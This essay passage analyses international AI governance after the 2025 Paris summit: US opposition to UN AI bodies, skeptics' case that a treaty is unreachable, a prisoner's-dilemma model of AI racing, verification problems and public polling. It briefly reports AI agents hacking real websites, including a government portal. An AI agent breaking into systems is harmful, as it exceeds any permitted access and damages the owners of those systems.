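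She also found the timing awkward. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Board is the kind of international body that the Americans did not want more of. The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026.

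Trump took up the theme himself on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He spoke of "super intelligence", or SI, his administration's name for AI since September. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, adding that the United States would not allow it. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes that AI agents built by OpenAI had by then hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Trump's remark about bad elements was a small concession that AI could be dangerous, but he still opposed international rules.

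### The stated grounds, and who shared them

American officials have most often cited sovereignty as their reason for rejecting global governance of AI. Kratsios invoked it in his speeches in New York and New Delhi, and it also appears in the US explanation of its vote on military AI and in its objection to the scientific panel. The Biden administration accepted a milder version when it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that national approaches would differ. But it also took its own AI resolution to the General Assembly, where 120 states co-sponsored it, as Sierra Leone's foreign minister reminded the Security Council. The claim that the UN threatens sovereignty merely by taking up AI is new with the present administration.

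The argument about innovation has changed in a similar way. Biden's officials had relied on voluntary testing, and in Seoul they endorsed innovation as a goal alongside safety. Kratsios went further, telling the New Delhi summit that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. This is a serious argument where rules are expensive to follow, because a large firm can afford lawyers and a small one often can't. It is weaker against a panel that writes reports. It also assumes that the risks are speculative. This is the sharpest break from the Biden administration, which had signed a warning of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the administration's rejection of global rules to its disbelief in dangers large enough to require them.

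The Trump administration's distrust of the UN extends far beyond AI. American diplomats complained about references to gender and development goals in a report on cybersecurity, and they wanted the organisation to return to its core missions. The American preference for other venues is older than Trump's second term, though opposing UN bodies by vote is new. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote while Guterres's advisory board on AI was at work that the United States and its allies were worried about UN involvement. Washington had also launched its own political declaration on military AI, which the Greek prime minister mentioned in the Security Council as one of the existing sources of norms.

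Fear of Chinese influence is the reason that has been most consistent across administrations. Restrictions on chip sales to China ran from Trump's first term through Biden's, and the worry that CEPA reported was also about China. There is little evidence of what earlier administrations thought about Chinese influence in AI bodies specifically, but nothing suggests that a different president would be unconcerned about it. American officials rarely mention this reason in public at the UN. Kratsios did not name China in either speech, though in New Delhi he alluded to "competitor nations".

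This fear also fits badly with the US vote against the UN panel. In July 2025 the White House proposed participating in international bodies so that China would not fill the gap. Voting against the panel leaves China more room to influence it, and Beijing has quickly presented itself as the UN's supporter. A defender of the vote could answer that joining a body lends it authority, and that a weak UN process is worth less to China than a strong one. Participating and opposing rest on different guesses about whether these bodies will ever matter.

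### What exactly Washington refuses

The United States has rejected advisory AI bodies at the UN as well as rule-making ones, though its officials usually describe their target as control. Kratsios spoke of "centralized control", and the diplomats in the disarmament committee spoke of a "global governance regime". But the bodies they have opposed can't control anything. The scientific panel will issue an annual report summarizing existing research, and the dialogue is a place for governments to talk. Stan notes that the G20 can't compel its members either.

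The best defence of this position is that weak texts can gain force over time. Governments cite agreed language when they regulate at home, as Stan says of the G20, and a panel's findings could become the basis for demands that the United States would later have to resist. The diplomats' phrase about starting down a path expresses the same concern, which is reasonable for institutions in general. But Washington seems to object to standing bodies, and above all to the UN. It can't be objecting to soft commitments alone, because it endorsed a nonbinding text in New Delhi.

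The United States still cooperates with other countries on some AI matters. In New Delhi Kratsios announced a programme to bring partner countries' companies into American AI exports, new financing from several American agencies and a World Bank fund, and Peace Corps volunteers to help governments use the technology. He hoped these measures would become "an occasion for bilateral diplomacy". He also announced an industry-led initiative on open and secure standards for AI agents. In 2026 the administration also held talks on AI with China.

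Most of these offers to partners concern the sale and use of American products. They would tie other countries more closely to the United States, and some of those countries may well benefit. But the offers don't require developers to hold back dangerous models or give governments a way to check what other governments are building. The standards for agents come closest to the aims of Bletchley, and Kratsios wants industry to lead that work.

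## The case that the retreat shows lasting intractability

If the structural reading is right, no election can remove the pressures that led the United States and Britain to step back in 2025. A lead in AI is valuable, a rival's work is hard to check, and a government that talks about growth instead of danger can attract investment. The published case for this view rests mostly on the technology and the rivalry between the United States and China, and much less on the Paris summit.

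### What skeptics concluded in 2025 and 2026

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) came close to concluding from the summit that coordination would stay intractable. He wrote that hopes for international coordination against existential risks were "utterly collapsing". He had tried to write that one bad summit did not end the project begun at Bletchley, but by the time he published he no longer believed it. He also thought that some racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, had become inevitable. Yet he did not rule out future cooperation, and he expected advancing capabilities, and probably disasters, to make governments think again, perhaps in a hurry. Transformer instead concluded from the same summit that countries left to themselves put narrow interests above collective security, and that this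 made binding agreements more necessary.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, went much further. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, they argued that AI's presence throughout civilian and military life creates "insurmountable barriers to cooperation, regardless of political conditions". On this view, a change of president would not help, because the obstacle lies in the technology. They called efforts to control AI itself "doomed to fail", but they proposed governance through "AI cartels", small groups of leading states and companies that would agree on standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

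Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that authoritarian countries would keep going and that nobody had a means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. Quartz summarised his thesis as the prize being too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it. Anthropic has also argued, in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping China catch up. The company sells frontier models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

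Anthropic's position later changed. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress notes that the employees did not define the pacing mechanisms, so Anthropic could endorse the letter without answering Amodei's question about enforcement.

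Hunter Ash, a blunter skeptic, wrote that compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that there is "no pause button". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes him in order to disagree.

Some strategists plan for a world without agreement. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make itself resilient whatever course the technology takes, without relying on restricting its pace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), look to deterrence, in which each great power would refrain from destabilising AI projects because its rivals could sabotage them. Someone could support either proposal and still think a treaty possible, as long as they thought a government shouldn't count on one.

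In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) envisages ten years for safety work if there is strong international cooperation. Without it, he allows one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if only a leading company is willing to act.

### From summit promises to binding limits

None of these writers gives a complete argument that the summits' failure means future treaties will fail too, so the version below is a reconstruction.

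1. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 cost governments almost nothing, and nobody could enforce them.
2. Governments dropped even these commitments once they seemed to cost something.
3. Binding limits on frontier AI would cost far more.
4. Governments are therefore even less likely to accept binding limits, or to keep them.

The claim that the early commitments were cheap is secure, since none of them bound a government to a limit or an inspection.

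Refusing to sign the Paris statement broke no safety promise, so the claim that governments dropped their safety commitments needs more care. Ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on risk thresholds, and the absence of those proposals is better evidence for the claim. The governments that signed in Paris failed to follow through as much as the two that refused.

France had a plain motive for shifting the summit's focus away from safety. Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, described the summit as a springboard for Macron's investment announcement and a sales pitch for French technology. Transformer reported endless promotion of Mistral, a French developer that former digital minister Cédric O had helped found. Any host would have an incentive to spend a summit on investment rather than catastrophic risk, because it keeps most of the investment it attracts, whereas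 the benefits of safer technology go to everyone.

Investment figures also support this explanation. Private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion, Chatham House reports, and China's total was set to grow by 48 per cent to $98 billion in 2025. The two countries together outspend the rest of the world, which leaves other governments competing hard for the remaining investment. But wanting investment is not enough by itself to push safety aside, since Britain and South Korea also had AI industries to promote when they hosted AI summits, and both put severe risks on the agenda.

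The timing of the change gives skeptics a stronger point, because the softening began before voters replaced the governments of Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct that dealt heavily with risk, including models that might copy themselves, according to Lawfare. By 2024 its ministers were also giving attention to the benefits, and the leaders in Seoul had left out Bletchley's warning of catastrophe. The softening was mild, though, and the G7 ministers still noted risks repeatedly.

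### A Labour refusal and a Republican one

Keir Starmer's Labour government and Donald Trump's Republican administration agree on little, so a skeptic can take their joint refusal as evidence that party makes no difference. Peter Kyle's record also counts against the view that a change of party is enough. He had demanded binding requirements on AI companies while in opposition, then served in a government that would not sign a nonbinding text.

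Britain's official complaint that the text did too little about national security weakens this point. So does the suspicion that Britain was following Washington. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, joked that Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. If he was right, the two refusals had one cause and should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Britain's dependence on the United States is lasting, but it would also draw Britain towards an agreement as soon as an American president wanted one.

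The United States and China make a better comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that lawmakers in both countries appeared to be backing away from ambitious rules on large-scale AI because each government feared falling behind the other. Both were responding to the same pressure, even though one country is a democracy and the other a one-party state. These were domestic rules, but a government that will not bind its own companies for fear of falling behind a rival has the same reason to avoid binding them by treaty.

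### The incentive to defect

Game theory can specify exactly when a lead is worth too much for restraint to last. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

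Suppose *A* is 11, *B* is 1, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 2. These numbers are illustrative and not RAND's. If both countries are careful, each can expect 6, halfway between 11 and 1. A country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance of 11 and a 20 per cent chance of 1, so its expected payoff is 9, or 7 after subtracting *c* for the danger. Its careful rival can expect 3, or 1 after the same subtraction. In each cell below, the first number is country 1's expected payoff and the second is country 2's.

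| | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if country 2 takes care, and 4 instead of 1 if country 2 accelerates. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 4, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint declaration in favour of care does not change the payoffs. The dilemma arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting *c*, the loss from the danger. Here the gain is 3 and the loss is 2.

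If the penalty for danger is 4 instead of 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 5, less than the 6 it would have got by staying careful, so two careful countries have no reason to accelerate. But a careful country with a reckless rival gets −1, and would do better to accelerate too and get 2. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which each side wants to be careful if, and only if, it expects the other to be careful. Mowshowitz similarly objected that AI companies face a "Stag Hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the skeptics' framing.

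Whether a government accelerates depends largely on how it rates the prize against the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a very large value for *A* − *B*. His officials' talk of "so-called existential risk" implies a small *c*. Given those beliefs, acceleration is the rational choice. Trump was not the first to value the prize so highly. In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China had already recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that American policymakers and think tanks often assume that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

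Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States risks provoking the race it fears. If they are right, the symmetrical table overstates China's temptation to accelerate, at least for now.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other later for cheating. AGI makes this harder. In Abraham and colleagues' multi-round version of the model, the game ends when someone builds AGI, so a country that cheats near the end may never be punished. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expects AGI within two years therefore has more reason to cheat than one that expects it in thirty.

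Vaynman and Volpe, the firmest skeptics, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Unlike those who believe the leader would gain a decisive advantage, they think any lead will be too short and uncertain to remake the international order. If so, the gain from defecting is modest, and their pessimism has to rest almost entirely on the difficulty of verification.

### Why checking is hard

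The same AI system can manage a company's supplies or coordinate a swarm of armed drones. To be sure which it was doing, an inspector would need to see the algorithms, the training data and how its owners use it. Such access could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets to a rival, so Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse it even when both sides would gain from restraint. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a state can easily hide military work behind civilian activity and an inspection thorough enough to find it would expose too much.

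Skeptics contrast AI with nuclear power. States let international inspectors into nuclear plants because the plants are few, visible and separate from the rest of the economy. A rival learns little about tanks or aircraft from visiting a reactor. On this account, an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would lack the conditions that made the original acceptable.

Their argument is stronger against some agreements than others. An agreement on what a model may do, or which armies may use it, would require the intrusive access they describe, but a limit on the computing power used to train a model might not, because inspectors could count the chips in a building without reading the code that runs on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect that frontier development may continue to require large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy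 to monitor, though they accept that more efficient algorithms could make it harder to track.

Even imperfect checking can change the incentives. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on building verification into chips, argues that a state that can detect cheating quickly can abandon the agreement at once and deny the cheat a large lead. This answers the objection that one side would always gain by breaking an agreement. In the illustrative numbers, suppose quick detection raises the careful country's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent. Accelerating alone is then worth 5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 from mutual care, so mutual care becomes stable without any improvement in trust.

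A skeptic can answer that the two governments must first agree to the monitoring, and each has reason to suspect the other of hiding something. Delay may also strengthen the skeptic's case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, concedes "significant political obstacles" today and warns that some advances in AI would rule out robust verification. These difficulties are serious but not "insurmountable", and they vary with political conditions, because how much a government will show inspectors depends partly on how much it fears the alternative.

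### Does refusing a cheap text predict refusing a costly one?

The best objection to this argument is that states often decline to sign empty texts but keep agreements that serve them. A declaration doesn't change any state's payoffs. Enforcement, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, lowers the payoff from defecting, so a government could sensibly refuse a declaration and accept an enforced treaty. Britain did something like this on a small scale in February 2025, when its cyber agency co-signed the French risk analysis while Downing Street refused to sign the Paris statement. The Future of Life Institute, which is not opposed to treaties, had also opposed the statement.

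Signing a summit text is also weak evidence that a country will act on it. Tech Policy Press compared the AI summits to the COP climate conferences, which in its view never mitigated climate risks in the way the AI summits still could. If countries signed climate texts for years without taking costly action, a missing signature in Paris is poor evidence that they will never take costly action on AI.

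Some binding rules would also impose only a small burden. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the burden of third-party safety audits and location checks on chips at "maybe another 1%". A full pause would be a far greater burden, but most people who discuss one want it to be mutual. The reconstructed argument does not distinguish modest duties, which a racing country could accept, from limits that might decide the race.

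Skeptics can reasonably reply that a verified agreement serves a government only if that government believes in the danger. In Paris, the host dismissed the worst dangers, and the Americans reportedly demanded that the statement not mention them. Officials who will not mention a risk in a nonbinding statement are unlikely to open their data centres to inspectors because of it. Britain, which refused the text for having too little substance, could also have proposed a fuller one, but it did not do so publicly at the time.

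The reply also has a practical side. Just Security has defended international forums against the charge that they are talk shops, arguing that governments without trusted channels will watch harms unfold and have no effective way to respond together. A skeptic can fully accept this argument. If treaties grow out of such channels, a government that neglects them while the stakes are low will not have them when the stakes rise.

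But the reply relies on what particular officials believed about the danger, and officials can change their minds or lose their jobs. The inference that governments unwilling to make easy commitments will also refuse demanding ones therefore holds while governments rate the danger low, but becomes much weaker if they stop. Verification would remain difficult under any government, so that difficulty is the more durable part of the structural case.

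### What the structural reading predicts

The reading is useful only if some events after 2025 would count against it. Another declaration or a telephone line between capitals would not refute it, because it is consistent with cooperation that leaves both sides free to race. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms above, though none of the skeptics has published them as a list.

| Subject | Expected on the structural reading | Evidence against it |
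|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | No verified American-Chinese limit on frontier AI, whoever governs | A limit that both accept and can check |
| Changes of government | Friendlier language and more signatures, but no costly restraint | A new government accepts costly limits that its predecessor refused |
| Talks between rivals | Warnings about accidents and general discussion of risk | Either side lets the other inspect its large AI facilities |
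| Safety institutes | Testing continues where it serves national security, mostly among allies | The American and Chinese institutes share sensitive test results |
| Summits | Hosts go on using them to attract investment | A host with much investment to lose presses for enforceable limits |

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took a similar view after the American and Chinese leaders met in September 2026. The two governments had agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents. VOA reported that he thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He still saw value in the talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

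The lack of a treaty by the end of 2026 is weak evidence for the structural reading, because someone who blamed the retreat on particular governments would not have expected one so soon either. The two readings differ more sharply on what happens when a government that fears advanced AI takes office, or when an accident frightens governments already in office.

An accident is the harder case for skeptics, since by their own mathematics a large enough shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. A skeptic has to argue that the capabilities that make AI frightening also make a lead more valuable. On that view, a serious accident would bring stricter controls at home and better hotlines, but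 no mutual limits. IFP has recommended that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. If the skeptics are right, the two sides may well agree on guidelines, but the talks will stall over requests to inspect data centres.

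## The case that it was a passing cycle, or the wrong thing to measure

Two replies to the structural reading appeared within weeks of the Paris summit. The first is that the retreat was a real loss but a reversible one, because it followed the political cycle. The second is that summit declarations were the wrong thing to measure, so little was lost. People easily confuse the two because both are reassuring about Paris, but a strong declaration at a future summit would be good news only if the first is right, and would matter little if the second is.

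### A mood that would shift again

In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that the mood had shifted and would shift again. He wrote that such sudden changes lead people to overcorrect, and that many were already treating safety concerns as obsolete. The consensus about AI had been different each year from 2022 to 2025, so he expected it to change again in 2026. He gave the example of COVID, which people first wrongly dismissed and then wrongly expected to transform society for good.

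This argument rests on a few past changes, and it doesn't show which way the consensus will move next. The consensus could move further away from safety, and Wildeford himself thought that India, as the next host, would probably repeat France's mistakes. His forecast that the mood would change has held up well. By October 2026, even the leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). President Trump was still resisting a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. American policy has not changed with the mood, so the case that the retreat was part of a political cycle now depends mostly on a change of officials.

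Other writers also blamed particular people and events. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* credits the Seoul meeting with strengthening global governance and introduces the reversal with "Then came Trump and Paris". But it also says that public interest was already declining by Seoul, which is evidence against dating the change to Trump's election. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* calls Paris a setback for managing global AI risk. Its title alludes to the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI research fell sharply and later recovered. However, the commentary urges continued work on safety and doesn't promise that the downturn will end by itself.

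The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption* applies similar reasoning to Britain. The Labour government was trying to repair relations with the European Union while hoping to benefit from Trump's new trade policy. It had also promised legal guardrails for the most powerful AI systems. The firm's lawyers suggested that the refusal might be "more about rhetoric and signals" than a major change of policy. If they were right, Britain could easily reverse course. It has since moved towards a global AI agreement.

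### What was unusual about February 2025

When the summit closed, Trump had been president for three weeks. He had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on taking office and did not yet have an AI strategy of his own. Officials in that position have a reason to refuse whatever their predecessors built, so an early refusal is weak evidence of what they will accept once they have a policy. This explanation has since grown weaker, because by September the administration had a strategy and its settled view was harsher than its first reaction.

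The choice of host mattered too. Each host sets its own agenda, and the series has only informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update written after the New Delhi summit. A permanent staff might have carried the unfinished work on risk thresholds from Seoul to Paris. Without one, the French could drop it and promote investment instead. A later host could bring the subject back for the same reason, and hosts have been announced through 2028. The Oxford Martin School recommends a more durable secretariat and coordinated agendas, which would make the summits less dependent on any one host.

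Politicians in Paris also had no recent AI disaster to respond to. Jared Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) describes how far experts disagreed about the danger. According to the International AI Safety Report, some placed the gravest risks decades away and others within a few years. Yoshua Bengio regarded AI as a potential threat to human existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S." A minister who wanted to focus on investment could cite a famous scientist in support. Doing so became harder in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real websites.

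The last part of the mechanism is public opinion. If voters wanted international rules and officials had not yet suffered politically for ignoring that wish, the retreat could end once officials did.

### What voters said about international rules

Polls on AI are common, but few ask about agreements between countries. The pre-retreat baseline is ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), a YouGov survey that the campaign group commissioned two weeks before Bletchley. The later polls are *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

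| Survey | Who answered | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, October 2023 | British voters | A global watchdog to regulate AI | 78% for, 8% against |
| ControlAI, October 2023 | British voters | An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% for |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% for |
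| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 55% for, 26% against |

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* pools surveys and gives similar averages: 59.5 per cent support for an AI treaty (four questions in one country) and 61.6 per cent for international governance (ten questions in ten countries).

The Maryland survey is the most useful of these because respondents read arguments on both sides before they answered. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a weapons treaty convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give enemies an advantage. Support for the treaty was down from 81 per cent in 2024, but most people still favoured it, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. These large majorities did not stop the United States from voting against a much milder UN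 resolution on military AI that autumn.

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the named options, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. People who placed more importance on monitoring advanced AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, while those more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or private companies.

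This pattern counts against the expectation that fear of AI will lead directly to a treaty, since a frightened public may want its own government in charge. The AI Policy Institute found a similar gap in 2026, when 78 per cent of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation but 55 per cent supported coordination with allies. Among Republicans, 72 per cent supported export controls against adversaries, while 49 per cent supported international coordination. The institute's coordination question mentioned only allies, whereas the hardest agreement to reach would be with China.

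Domestic rules, by contrast, are extremely popular, even when pollsters mention the drawbacks. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 86 per cent of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent were against. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. These results are evidence against the claim that voters would punish a president for restraint. None of the surveys in the table described a treaty that required American companies to admit foreign inspectors, so they don't show what voters would think of one.

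Polls also give each person equal weight, but an American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, where each state has two senators regardless of population. A proposal with 60 per cent support nationwide can easily fail there.

### Why officials had not felt it

British support for a global AI watchdog stood at 78 per cent more than a year before Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Just before the summit, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults and found 87 per cent in favour of laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. The retreat happened despite this support, so public opposition to AI rules can't explain it. For public opinion to end the retreat, voters will have to care more about AI than they did in 2025 and know whom to blame.

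There is some evidence that the public cares more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 per cent of likely American voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). In the United States, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that large majorities wanted the government to give priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times reported that 67 per cent of respondents in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

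It is less clear whom voters blame, since few Americans in that poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, more people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24 per cent) than on any other issue. A voter who wants an international agreement but sees no difference between the parties has no obvious way to vote for one. A politician could try to claim the issue, but until one does, public concern will influence policy only weakly through elections.

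### Is four years long enough?

A skeptic can accept that moods and governments change and still expect no durable treaty. Suppose each presidential election has an even chance of producing a president who keeps an existing agreement. The agreement then has a one in eight chance of surviving three elections. If the chance at each election is 80 per cent, it survives all three about half the time. China's leaders can make the same estimate, and they would have little reason to give up something permanent for an American promise that might last four years. On this view, the political cycle is a lasting obstacle to a treaty, so an optimist who relies on it has accepted the skeptic's claim that the problem is structural.

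If cheating can be detected quickly and each side gives up only a little at a time, neither loses much when a new president walks away from an agreement. Even a short agreement would be worth having if the most dangerous period of AI development were also short. But inspections take time to set up, so a government that starts late in its term may leave its successor very little to keep.

The skeptic can also dispute that there was a cycle. In 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that, according to Lawfare, was mainly concerned with the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. It left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats. Lawfare saw the same shift in other international forums. A defender of the political-cycle reading can answer that the G7 works by consensus, so the United States alone could have kept those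 subjects out. But the G7's tone had begun to soften in 2024, while Biden was president.

### Too many countries in the room

One argument that the Paris summit was the wrong thing to measure is that its guest list determined the outcome in advance. Perlo notes that only a few states, mainly the United States and China, control the computing power needed for frontier AI. Countries that train no frontier models cannot offer to limit them, and a text that about a hundred delegations could discuss was always likely to deal with what most countries want from AI, such as jobs, languages, energy and access to technology. The statement would probably have been much the same whether or not the United States and China were capable of a serious agreement, so it is weak evidence about whether they are.

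The French also seem to have wanted a modest result. An analysis carried by eTrade for all, a UN-backed platform on digital trade, described a "deliberate reduction in ambition" that included calling the document a "statement" instead of a "declaration". The analysis welcomed the change as a leap forward from speculative risks to tangible ones. Mark MacCarthy's view doesn't fit the political-cycle reading well, because he hoped there would be no swing back. But he agreed that the summit was a poor guide to what governments were doing about dangerous models. He wrote that the next thing to watch was whether the American safety institute would survive Trump's review of Biden's policies.

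Company promises are a better measure than signatures, because someone can check them. In the week when the summit supposedly failed, the companies' record was mixed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker in which six firms had fully met their Seoul commitments by the deadline of 10 February 2025, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short. Wildeford was more positive about the same commitments. By his count, every top company investing billions in AI was now covered by one, with new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. But Wildeford also complained that nobody seemed to care that the French developer Mistral had promised a framework in Seoul and produced none.

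Coordination may also happen through unofficial diplomacy. American and Chinese experts have met repeatedly in Track 2 dialogues, where academics and former officials discuss what their governments can't or won't say in public. ITU reports that such meetings have produced joint statements on preventing misuse and loss of control, and have informed official negotiations. The meetings aren't binding, but they involve people from the two countries that matter most, which a communiqué with sixty signatures may not.

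Small meetings leave some countries out. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian and the United Nations gathered all 193 member states in Geneva. China has no seat at the G7, and Washington rejects forums like the one in Geneva. Former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) doubts that agreement has to begin with a few powers. He argues that all governments should be able to accept a ban on superintelligence, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. His argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and many do not believe this.

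### The lesson of the climate conferences

Governments have been holding very large meetings on the shared danger of climate change for decades. The first Conference of the Parties (COP) took place in Berlin in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the causes of warming. Perlo recounts how Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, urged countries to look for common ground. Two years later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, partly because China, as a developing country, had no obligation to cut emissions. Several weaker texts followed, and governments reached the Paris Agreement only at the twenty-first conference. Its central provisions on cutting emissions are not binding.

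A defender of the wrong-measure reading can point out that one bad meeting, such as Copenhagen in 2009, did not show what would happen six years later. A skeptic can reply that governments negotiated for two decades, got a binding treaty early on at Kyoto, and still failed because one great power stayed out. Kyoto is the more troubling precedent for AI because American politicians feared that limiting their own country would let China grow without restraint, which is close to what Trump's officials fear now.

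Perlo identifies two limits to the comparison with climate. AI involves a sharper security rivalry, and a few states control the most advanced computing power, whereas emissions come from everywhere. This concentration would make an AI agreement easier to reach because it would need fewer parties, perhaps only two at the start, rather than nearly two hundred governments. But the rivalry would make agreement harder because each party would have more to fear from the other's cheating. Secretly burning coal lowers a country's manufacturing costs, while secretly training a powerful model may give it a military advantage.

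The two cases also differ in timing. A twenty-year process was too slow even for a problem that builds up over generations, and AI is moving much faster. Perlo therefore wanted the next summit to start work on binding agreements, with draft texts prepared in advance. He did not regard summits as irrelevant, but the New Delhi summit ended with another nonbinding declaration.

### Discounting every failure

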